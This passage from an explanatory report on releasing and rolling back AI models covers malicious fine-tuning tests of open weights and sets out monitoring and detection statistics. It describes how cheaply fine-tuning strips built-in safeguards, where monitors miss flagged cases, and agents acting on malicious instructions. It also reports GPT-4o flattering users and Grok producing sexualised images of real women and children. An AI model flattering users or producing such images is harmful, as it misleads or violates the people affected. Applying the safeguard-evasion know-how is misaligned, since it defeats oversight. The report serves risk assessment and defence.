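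The researchers then tried to make the model as capable as possible in each field. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They reserved a set of professional-level challenges for the final evaluation.

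The main comparison was with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open model, with browsing. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

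The cybersecurity training achieved little. The modified model scored below o3, and in simulated networks that required a chain of steps, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. A few weeks of specialist training could not easily fix these in a model that had already been trained extensively as an agent.

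OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

This design addresses a flaw in ordinary safety tests of open models, which measure how often the released version refuses harmful requests. An attacker can remove the refusals, so it is more useful to measure what the model can do without them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats malicious fine-tuning as part of any worst-case assessment of open weights. Yet Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

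The tests could have underestimated the danger of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and most of their evaluations were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overstated how much risk gpt-oss added.

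A harder problem is that the staff could use only the methods of 2025, whereas an attacker can apply the methods of any later year to the same weights. A developer can allow for this by requiring a wide margin below the danger level, but nobody knows how wide it should be. The tests also covered only severe misuse, and a release can go wrong in other ways. Fine-tuning a model for cyberattacks would not reveal that it gives bad medical advice, for example, and the developer could not recall that model either.

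### Safeguards meant to survive modification

If nobody can recall the weights, another approach is to build in safeguards that are hard to remove. These safeguards have to be in the weights themselves, because anyone who runs the model can switch off separate software that screens requests and answers.

Researchers have tried using further training to make a finished model's refusals harder to undo, or to make the model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. They measure these defences by how many fine-tuning steps an attacker needs to undo them. Each step adjusts the model's weights using a small batch of examples. Developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, but Casper and colleagues report that the best methods withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found at least one highly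 effective attack against each of the 21 open models they tested, including five with special defences.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model works better than trying to remove it after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents on potentially dangerous biology from the data. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a small language model then judged which of these to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through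 a search tool.

How well filtering works also depends on how developers do it. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction, and found no substantial effect on biology scores.

Ten thousand steps of training cost little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker with suitable training text and the necessary skill could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100. In their experiments with protein models, they restored the lost abilities for about $80 even in the largest model. The main obstacle may therefore be finding the right data, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how large an obstacle this is.

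*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tests a newer method that filters unwanted knowledge out of the training data and also suppresses it during training. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. At about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the model's predictions back to the level of an unfiltered model, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model, so the attack still requires little additional training.

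The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. But Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled person can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Even a safeguard that stops 99 out of 100 attackers may only delay the release of an unprotected version. A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and rely on them mainly to slow misuse and prevent accidents.

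### The case for publishing weights

A developer that withholds a model's weights gives up the substantial benefits of open release. Outside researchers can study an open model's internal workings, repeat the developer's tests and look for faults that the developer missed or would prefer not to disclose. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the most advanced. Hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data can run an open model on their own machines, people who speak languages that large companies neglect can adapt it, and defenders against cyberattacks can use it.

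Open weights also protect users from unwanted changes. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep it and return to it if they dislike its successor, whereas GPT-4o's users had to persuade OpenAI to bring the model back. Once weights are published, each user, rather than the developer, decides whether to roll back their own copy. This helps users when the developer's new version is faulty, but it is dangerous when a fault harms other people.

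Another argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If a similar model is already public, withholding a new one gives little protection. Comparison with other open models supported the release of gpt-oss on this ground. But small increases in risk can add up. If each of ten releases raises the best open model's score on a dangerous task by three points, no single increase looks alarming, yet the total is 30 points. Wallace et al. and Tse et al. both warn of this, and the remedy is to set an absolute limit as well as comparing each model with the last.

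The argument is also weaker for a model that leads its field. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news report, explains that the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5 at finding flaws, slightly above the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was worse than both at exploiting them. Its score on one exploitation test was 54.4, up from 24.4 for the previous version.

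Z.ai released the model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, whose framework the company co-wrote, selected security partners examined the model first, other users then got access through Z.ai's own service, and Z.ai released the weights last. It published them on August 28, two weeks after the announcement. While it hosted the model, Z.ai could still restrict or withdraw it, and could learn from real use before giving up that control.

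Two weeks of hosted use can reveal faults that appear quickly in ordinary traffic. It is a poor test of what happens after someone modifies the weights to remove the safeguards, because users of a hosted service cannot modify the weights freely. The developer has to simulate that attack itself, as OpenAI did, or give trusted outsiders enough access to try it.

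## Recovery time and the harm that remains after rollback

A rollback can be possible but slow. OpenAI needed about a day to undo the GPT-4o update that flattered users, whereas Microsoft once expected to spend weeks returning to an earlier image model. Even a fast rollback cannot take back an email that an AI agent has already sent. The expected-loss formula represents these two problems as the recovery time, Tr, and the remaining harm, R.

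### The parts of recovery time

Recovery starts when someone with the authority decides what to do. Staff can often mitigate the fault, reducing the harm with a quick measure before repairing the cause. They then restore the old version and confirm that the fault has stopped reaching users.

The GPT-4o case shows these parts separately. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

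Mitigation is often the fastest way to help users because no one has to understand the fault first. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* recommends preparing measures that work against many different problems, and judging a team by its time to mitigate rather than its time to fix. Switching off a tool is one such measure. Suppose a mitigation takes effect after a quarter of a day and removes 70% of the daily harm, and the rollback is complete after two days. The total harm is then equal to 0.775 days of the unmitigated fault (0.25 + 0.3 × 1.75) instead of two. The reduction is smaller if the mitigation is itself a hurried, untested change that causes a new fault.

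Confirming the repair is easy when the fault was a crash, but harder when it was rare or subtle. If staff needed 40 days of traffic to notice a small rise in bad medical advice, two days of normal-looking traffic after the rollback are weak evidence that the fault is gone. They can, however, check that every server runs the old version and repeat any test that reliably produced the fault.

### Estimating recovery time

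Rehearsals give the most direct evidence of recovery time. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* compares an untried recovery process to a ladder that people use for the first time during a fire evacuation. But a rehearsal mostly measures how long it takes to restore the old version, because the participants already know they will roll back and skip the argument about whether the fault is serious enough to justify a rollback.

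*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. On average, engineers took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate an incident in a generative AI service as in other cloud services (1.12 time units compared with 0.65). The length of a unit is unknown because Microsoft did not allow the researchers to publish real durations.

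Engineers used a rollback in only 15.2% of the high-severity AI incidents. Many of the others had causes that a rollback cannot remove, such as worn-out graphics processors or network failures. The study also found that engineers resolved incidents faster when an automatic monitor had reported them, partly because the alerts often included a link to a troubleshooting guide. A fault that monitoring misses may therefore take longer to repair, even after somebody reports it. Low-severity incidents stayed open longest because engineers gave them little priority, so a slight decline in the quality of a chatbot's answers could also take a long time to fix. These figures come from one company, and almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so a mature service may recover faster.

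Many organisations also set a recovery-time target, the longest disruption they will accept. A target is evidence of how long recovery takes only when staff have compared it with rehearsals and incidents. If three rehearsals took three, four and nine hours, a developer should not use its four-hour target as Tr.

A developer without its own records can look at industry surveys. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, measures failed deployment recovery time, which is how long a team takes to recover from a release that fails and needs immediate intervention. Harvey (2026) explains in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that the programme adopted this measure in 2023 because its predecessor, mean time to recover, also counted failures with outside causes, such as a data centre outage.

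DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 people. About 21% said their teams generally recovered in less than an hour, 35% in less than a day, 28% within a week, and 15% in more than a week. The figures cover all kinds of software and are respondents' estimates of their usual recovery time, not measurements of individual incidents. The survey question asks how long teams take to restore service after a change has degraded it, so some answers probably include detection time. A developer who uses these figures for Tr and then adds Td may count the same hours twice. The measure also leaves out faults that nobody considers urgent.

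### Why the slowest tenth matters more than the average

The formula uses an average recovery time, but a few slow cases usually account for most of that average. Suppose each respondent's team in the DORA survey had one failed release and recovered in the midpoint of the range it reported, or in six months for the slowest group. The 15% of teams that needed more than a week would then account for about 87% of all days of disruption.

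A short record can easily miss rare, slow rollbacks. Suppose each of a developer's rollbacks has a 90% chance of taking 0.1 days and a 10% chance of taking 40 days. The true average is 4.09 days, but a record of ten rollbacks has about a 35% chance of containing no slow case, which would lead the developer to estimate an average of 0.1 days. If detection is immediate, the test in the earlier worked example is worth about 4.1 units, but a developer relying on that record would value it at 0.1.

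*MTTR* (2024), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, shows how average incident durations can mislead. It compares two invented services whose incidents lasted 15 minutes on average. In one, durations stayed close to 15 minutes, while in the other most incidents were very short and a few were extremely long. The author averaged each group of 25 incidents, as a company might do each month. For the second service, these averages seemed to show recovery improving for months and then suddenly getting worse, although the service had not changed. The author believes that real incidents follow this pattern but offers no evidence in the post. Davidovič's Google report, *Incident Metrics in SRE*, also concludes from simulations and statistical analysis that average recovery times are a poor basis for decisions.

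What a developer's slow rollbacks had in common is more useful to know than how fast its typical rollback is. If the slow ones all involved partner clouds or customers' devices, the developer should expect a long recovery for the next change of that kind.

### Bing Image Creator

On December 18, 2024, Microsoft began moving Bing Image Creator, its free image generator, to PR16, a new version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft backtracks DALL-E 3 AI's 'PR16' upgrade after backlash*, Microsoft promised high-quality images in half the time. Users soon complained that the pictures looked cartoonish and lifeless and that the service blocked more requests, and some moved to ChatGPT.

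Microsoft had tested PR16 and found it "a bit better on average" than its predecessor, PR13, according to Neowin's *Microsoft rolls back Bing Image Creator's DALL-E 3 upgrade after user backlash*. An average can rise even if the model gets worse at the styles some users care about most, though nobody has shown that this happened.

In early January 2025, Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, announced that the company had reproduced some of the problems and would go back to PR13 until it could fix them. Windows Latest's *Bing Image Creator DALL-E 3 PR16* (2025) quotes him as saying that the rollback had started more than a week earlier and had reached all Pro subscribers and about 25% of the requests that used "boosts", the credits for faster images. He called the process "very slow" and expected it to take another two to three weeks.

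Microsoft therefore decided, within about two weeks of the release, to restore the old model, but expected this to take three to four weeks or more. On that estimate, the last users would have had PR16 for 35 to 42 days. That is close to the 40 days for the slow change in the worked example, even though Microsoft hosted the model, which normally makes rollback easy. A shortage of machines to run the slower PR13 may partly explain the delay.

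The remaining harm was small. Users had some disappointing pictures, and they could make new ones once they had the old model back. If PR16 had produced illegal images, Microsoft could hardly have left it running for weeks, and might have had to shut the service down while it prepared the old model.

### CrowdStrike

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, software that runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a configuration file to help Falcon detect new attack techniques. Developers who put AI models on customers' devices face the same recovery problem, although this file was not an AI model.

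CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file, but those that had received it crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices.

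Many of these devices could not download the correction because they crashed each time they started. Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* advised users to keep restarting the computer, perhaps 15 to 20 times, in the hope that it would stay online long enough to download the correction. If that failed, someone had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they needed the key first.

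Dark Reading's *Companies Struggle to Recover From CrowdStrike Crippling Falcon Update* reports that each machine took an average of 15 minutes to repair and that technicians could not do the work remotely. Repairing every affected device this way would have taken more than two million hours. The Star's *A medical drama unfolded at US hospital* (2024) reports that staff at the Duke hospitals in the United States had to repair 40,000 computers one by one. In the first few hours, the hospitals postponed about 20% of the day's surgeries to the following week.

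CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that by July 24, the number of Windows machines online with its software was back to more than 97% of the previous week's level. The figure reached about 99% on July 29, ten days after the release, and normally varies by about one percentage point from week to week. CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file in just over an hour, but its customers took more than a week to recover. Measuring only how fast the company could withdraw a file would have greatly underestimated the recovery time, Tr.

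CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new file that made the software read a 21st input when it had received only 20. Earlier tests had used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. The program that checked new files was based on the false assumption that all 21 inputs would be there. The company relied on that program and on its record of having released four files of this type without trouble.

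CrowdStrike tested new versions of its software extensively and released them in stages. It did not stage the release of these configuration files, which contained no program code and had to go out quickly. Yet a faulty file could crash a machine as a faulty program could, and the damage took as long to undo. Installing the file on a few ordinary Windows computers first would very probably have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike has since added tests for each new file, including rollback tests, and now releases the files in stages.

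### Recovery times in other incidents

Companies seldom publish when they learned of a fault, so the available dates often combine detection and recovery. For example, Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, reports that Google Earth's new AI feature lasted a day and an Instagram photo tool lasted a week, but not how long detection and removal each took. Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults is more precise about repair time. The fix for one fault, which sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers, took two weeks to reach every cloud platform that offered the model.

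| Incident | What the dates measure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery update, April 2025 | Start to end of the full rollback | About 24 hours |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, 2025 | First release of the repair to its arrival on the last platform | 14 days |
| o4-mini update, June 2025 | Release to rollback | Less than a week |
| Google Earth AI feature, 2026 | Launch to withdrawal | 1 day |
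| Instagram photo tool, 2026 | Launch to withdrawal | 1 week |

### Harm that rollback does not touch

What people can do about the harm that remains after a rollback depends on the kind of harm. If a faulty chatbot reveals a password, the owner can make the leaked copy useless by changing it. A patient whose diagnosis is revealed cannot change it and can only ask the people who have seen it to keep it private.

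When a coding tool writes faulty code, many people have to repair it. If an update makes the tool put an insecure login page into 1,000 customers' products, rolling back the update protects later customers but does not fix those 1,000 products. Each of the affected customers has to find and correct the flaw. An attacker may already have used the flaw to create a hidden account, which will still work after the customer repairs the page.

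A backup may restore deleted data, but any work done since that backup is lost. Withdrawing a model that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine prevents further poisonings, but the people it has already harmed need treatment and may not recover fully.

A model's outputs can also enter the training data of other models. If users post a faulty model's answers online, another developer may train on them before anyone notices the fault. To remove the effect, that developer would have to find the answers among billions of documents and retrain its model. The original developer cannot make it do so, and may never learn which models were trained on the answers.

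### The Grok images

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit photographs that other people had posted. Many users asked it to undress the women in the pictures or put them in bikinis, and some did the same with pictures of children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. It estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times more cautiously estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. Both figures measure images rather than victims. The campaign group's total includes invented people as well as real ones because the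 group did not examine users' requests.

X limited the feature to paying subscribers on January 9. On January 14, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The partial restriction came 11 days after the sampled period began, and the broader one came after 16 days.

At the campaign group's estimated rate of about 270,000 sexualised images a day, a restriction after two days would have prevented roughly 2.5 million of the 3 million images, but it would have come too late for the people in the other half a million. On January 15, the group found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still publicly available on X. Deleting them from X would not have removed the copies that people had saved or posted elsewhere.

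These images are part of R in the formula, and R grew each day the feature stayed open. The worst cases would have justified thorough testing even if X had been able to close the feature within an hour. Testing would also have taken little effort, because the behaviour was so common that a tester could have found it with a handful of requests. But the test would have helped only if the company had been willing to treat the result as a reason to delay the launch.

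### Undoing what an AI agent has done

An AI agent uses tools to act on the world, for instance by editing files, sending messages or buying things. When a developer rolls back a faulty agent, the consequences of its actions stay in place until someone reverses them one by one.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed. Engineers can always reset the agent's knowledge by deleting the latest part of its working text, but whether they can reset the world depends on the action. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. An action is reversible if another action can restore everything exactly as it was. It is compensable if it can't be undone exactly but a further action can produce an acceptable result. It is irreversible if compensation is impossible or too expensive.

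*Task-State Governance* (2026) gives examples of what agents that operate ordinary screens can and cannot undo. An agent can exactly reverse ticking a box on an unsubmitted form. If it sends a mistaken notification, it can compensate by sending a cancellation, although the recipients will have read both. Deleting an account's archives or completing a financial settlement is irreversible. The paper proposes an undo window that marks the effects the system cannot reverse, so that users do not assume that undoing an action restores everything.

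Reversing an action exactly often requires preparation. For example, the command that deleted a database doesn't contain the information needed to rebuild it. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore has engineers write each tool in three parts: one saves whatever the reversal will need, one performs the action, and one reverses it. Before deleting a database, the tool saves a copy of the database's structure and contents. *CoAgent* treats external emails and payments as irreversible, and its system holds them back until all agents earlier in the queue have finished their work.

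Other systems try to reverse whole sequences of actions. According to the survey of earlier work in *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. Another system, STRATUS, keeps a list of the actions taken and undoes them if a measure of severity gets worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that even fewer could reverse outside effects such as payments. Most of the systems do not record which actions followed from which memory, so if an attacker plants a false memory, the operator cannot list the actions that need correcting.

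*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It sorts 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. About 62% had no effect on the outside world. Of the 203 that did, it classes 115 (57%) as irreversible and only 31 as exactly restorable. These figures do not account for how often agents use each tool.

Under this definition, exact restoration is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first requirement. It can restore a web page that an agent altered, but it has no effect on readers who already believed the false version.

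Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undo worked in practice. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other writer's work in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes preserved that work. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

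The same problem arose in databases when an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and undoing the agent's change deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have reported a perfect recovery. Confirming a rollback therefore requires checking both that the fault is gone and that later work has survived.

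Small differences in the setting also changed the outcome. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with an unsaved plain-text draft and reopened it, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In a richer text editor, it was lost in all three. They chose their tests to check particular claims about undo, so the results show how undo can fail but not how often it does.

Asking a person to approve risky actions can prevent some harm before it needs undoing. The researchers applied their rules to records of earlier agent runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. The rules would have paused that action in all 29. A simpler rule, which paused only actions that write data, would have caught 18. The full rules caught the other 11 because they treated a visit to a web page as a possible way of leaking data. They made only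 nine more requests for approval than the simpler rule across 1,209 harmless runs. But the simpler rule already made 1,895, and people who see that many requests may start to approve them without looking.

Changing an agent's permissions can therefore alter R even if the model stays the same. An agent that only drafts emails lets its user delete a bad one before it is sent. Suppose the developer lets the agent send emails itself, and it sends 10,000 a day, 1% of them with a serious error. If the developer notices and rolls back within two hours, about eight people will have already received a harmful message.

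### Grading the remaining harm

A developer can rarely calculate R exactly before release, but it can usually judge what kind of repair would be possible. The four grades below adapt the classes for agent actions to AI changes in general. OpenAI's rules for severe risks include a related criterion, whether a harm would be "irremediable".

| Grade | What repair can achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|
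| 1. Fully repairable | Someone can restore the earlier state exactly, and no outsider has acted on the fault | A damaged private file with a complete saved copy |
| 2. Repairable at a known cost | A further action leaves the affected people about as well off as before | Usage allowances that a fault consumed and the company reset |
| 3. Partly repairable | Repair depends on other people or an unknown amount of work, and some loss is likely to remain | Insecure code in customers' products |
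| 4. Permanent | Nobody can reverse the harm or fully make up for it | A leaked diagnosis, circulating sexual images, a lasting injury |

The developer has to consider the number of people affected and the seriousness of the harm separately, because the grade does not measure either. A misspelt email to one customer cannot be recalled, but it matters far less than a repairable fault that closes a hospital for a day.

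People may also disagree about the grade. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tool ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, only 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were higher. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change. Graders should therefore write down these assumptions and choose the higher grade when they cannot tell who might see or use a faulty output.

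The grade can also rise while a fault stays undetected. If a chatbot leaks a password and the owner changes it within minutes, the harm may be no worse than grade 2. If the leak goes unnoticed for 40 days, an attacker may have used the password to copy a hospital's patient records, and changing the password will not undo that.

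## How the chance and speed of detection are measured

Before release, a developer can only estimate detection time from the volume of traffic, the share of it that monitoring covers and the quality of the monitor.

### Four links from failure to discovery

Suppose an update occasionally makes a chatbot recommend ten times the correct dose of a medicine. The developer's monitoring reveals the fault only if four things happen:

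- The failure leaves a trace. The log contains the wrong dose, though it doesn't show whether the user took it.
- The trace falls within coverage. The conversation took place on the developer's own service, for example, and not on a customer's private server.
- The monitor flags the conversation.
- A person recognises the cause. A reviewer has to see that the dose is wrong and then connect it with the update, instead of treating it as an isolated mistake.

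If the chances of these steps are 90%, 60%, 50% and 80%, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, a single failure has about a 22% chance of being discovered. Even a perfect monitor would raise that only to 43%, because the other steps would still fail as often as before.

Besides automated monitoring, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists reports from employees, feedback from users, and notification by regulators or the press as ways to discover problems. These work well for crashes, which anyone can recognise, but badly for wrong doses, because people who ask a chatbot about a dose usually don't know the answer. All these routes, including monitoring, also depend on staff connecting the problem with the change that caused it. In Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, staff at first did not connect a rise in complaints with a recent change.

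### The wait for the first flagged case

The middle two links, coverage and recall, determine how long a developer should expect to wait for its first useful alert:

Expected wait = 1 / (N × q × k × m) days

N is the number of conversations a day, and q is the share of them in which the failure occurs and leaves a trace. Coverage, k, is the share of traffic that is monitored, and recall, m, is the share of observed failures that the monitor flags. If N is a million, q is one in a million, k is 60% and m is 50%, the monitor flags 0.3 true cases a day on average, and the expected wait for the first one is about 3.3 days.

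Since failures arrive at random, the actual wait may be much longer, with about a 5% chance that no flagged case appears in the first ten days. If staff need three flagged cases to see a pattern, the expected wait for the third is also ten days. The detection time, Td, includes this wait and the time people need to review the alerts and find the cause.

A canary release that receives 1% of the traffic has 10,000 conversations a day, so the expected wait rises to about 333 days. A ten-day canary has about a 3% chance of producing any flagged cases. A clean result is therefore almost no evidence about this failure, although the same canary would take only minutes to reveal a crash that affects one request in a hundred.

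Examining only a sample of conversations lowers coverage in the same way. OpenAI calculates that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case if the true rate is about three in 100,000. One case may be too few for anyone to notice a new kind of failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper on OpenAI's simulated releases, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues assumed that their audit would find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample.

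With about 700,000 sampled messages, the lowest rate the audit could be expected to detect was 2.86 in 100,000. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten would be about 0.5%. The calculation uses such a small chance because it allows for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour and limits the risk of missing any of them to 5%. It assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that reaches ten cases. If graders recognised only half of the cases, the lowest detectable rate would be twice as high.

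### False alarms

The million-conversation service has 600,000 conversations a day within coverage. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it produces about 600 false alerts a day and 0.3 true ones, so about one alert in 2,000 is real. Reading every alert, at five minutes each, would take 50 hours a day. If staff have time for a random tenth of the alerts, the expected wait until somebody reads a true alert rises from 3.3 days to 33.

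A less sensitive monitor can then detect problems sooner. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers recall from 50% to 30% but cuts false alarms to 60 a day. Staff can read every alert, and the expected wait falls to about 5.6 days. A developer that reports its monitor's recall but not how many alerts its staff can read may greatly underestimate Td.

Using two monitors in sequence can also reduce the workload. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a defence against attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, in which classifiers that use little compute screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. If the first stage passes on 2% of the 600,000 conversations, the second examines only 12,000. If the second stage wrongly flags 0.5% of those, people have 60 false alarms to read. But failures that the first stage misses never reach the second, so if the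 stages catch 90% and 80% of the failures they receive, their combined recall is 72%.

Published scores for monitors often give little information about performance at such low false-alarm rates. A common score, AUROC, is the probability that a monitor ranks a random case it should flag above a random case it should not. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that combined a language model's internal activity with information visible from outside. On two datasets, the monitors had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, where 1 is perfect, but caught only 64% and 72% of the cases they should have flagged when thresholds were set for 5% false alarms. In the example, a 5% rate would mean 30,000 false alarms a day. At 0.1%, these monitors would presumably catch fewer cases.

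Gao found a larger gap with AI agents that had read malicious instructions. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but, at the 5% setting, flagged none of the 38 cases in which at least one of the agent's ten attempts was unsafe. When Gao applied two other monitors to new cases, thresholds intended for a 10% false alarm rate produced nearly twice that rate. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiment had slightly fewer than the 40 unsafe cases Gao had planned, but they show why a developer should check its thresholds on recent traffic.

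False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, a harmless task with ten checks has a 40% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Even at 0.1% per check, a monitor that checks each step of a 100-step task would raise an alarm on nearly 10% of harmless tasks. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms per task as well as per check.

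Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires many harmless examples. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent ones to set a threshold with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 5%. If the true rate were above 5%, the chance of all 59 staying below the threshold would be less than 5%. By the same reasoning, a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 examples.

If a monitor acts automatically, false alarms also affect users. Claude Fable 5 switches to a less capable model when its safeguards flag a question about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced these switches by about 85% in testing. After such an update, a developer has to measure recall again, because a monitor that flags fewer harmless questions may also flag fewer dangerous ones.

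### Noticing a fall in quality

Many faults make a model slightly worse at something it already gets wrong now and then. No single answer reveals such a fault, so the developer has to compare success rates. To compare two versions, it needs roughly this many cases from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the old and new versions. The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

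To detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 87%, the developer needs about 1,770 cases per version. But a fault might affect only 0.8% of requests, the share that Anthropic's routing fault affected at first. If it lowered the success rate on those requests by 30 points, overall success would fall by only 0.24 points, from 90% to 89.76%, and the developer would need about 248,000 cases per version. The required number varies with the inverse square of the fall, so a fall one tenth as large needs about 100 times as many cases.

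A canary with 10,000 conversations a day would supply 1,770 cases in just over four hours and 248,000 in about 25 days. Judging whether the answers succeeded is often slower than collecting them. Rao and colleagues cite research that found correct labels for live data are often delayed, costly or unavailable. At 200 answers a day, experts would need more than three years to grade the larger sample.

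Automated graders are faster, but their mistakes make a real difference look smaller. If a grader misjudges 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, a fall from 90% to 87% good answers appears as a fall from 82% to 79.6%. The developer then needs about 4,200 cases per version to detect it, instead of 1,770.

The developer needs far fewer cases if it knows which requests are affected. If the success rate is 60% for affected requests and 90% for similar unaffected ones, engineers can detect the difference with about 30 cases in each group. They could collect 30 affected requests from fewer than 4,000 in total. Recording the server, model version and settings used for each request makes such comparisons possible. However, engineers who compare 100 groups at 5% significance should expect about five false findings, so they need a stricter threshold or a second sample to confirm their findings.

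Comparing this week with last week can also mislead, because users' requests change. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between that model and the next. Edits to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. A canary avoids much of the problem by running both versions during the same period, if it assigns users to them at random.

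### Looking at the data more than once

The sample-size formula assumes that staff test once, after collecting all the data. In practice, they want to stop a bad release as early as possible, so they check the results every day. If they apply the 5% threshold at ten equally spaced checks and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%.

Sequential tests allow repeated checks without raising the overall chance of a false alarm. One simple method uses the same stricter threshold at every check. With ten checks, a threshold of about 1.1% keeps the overall chance at 5%.

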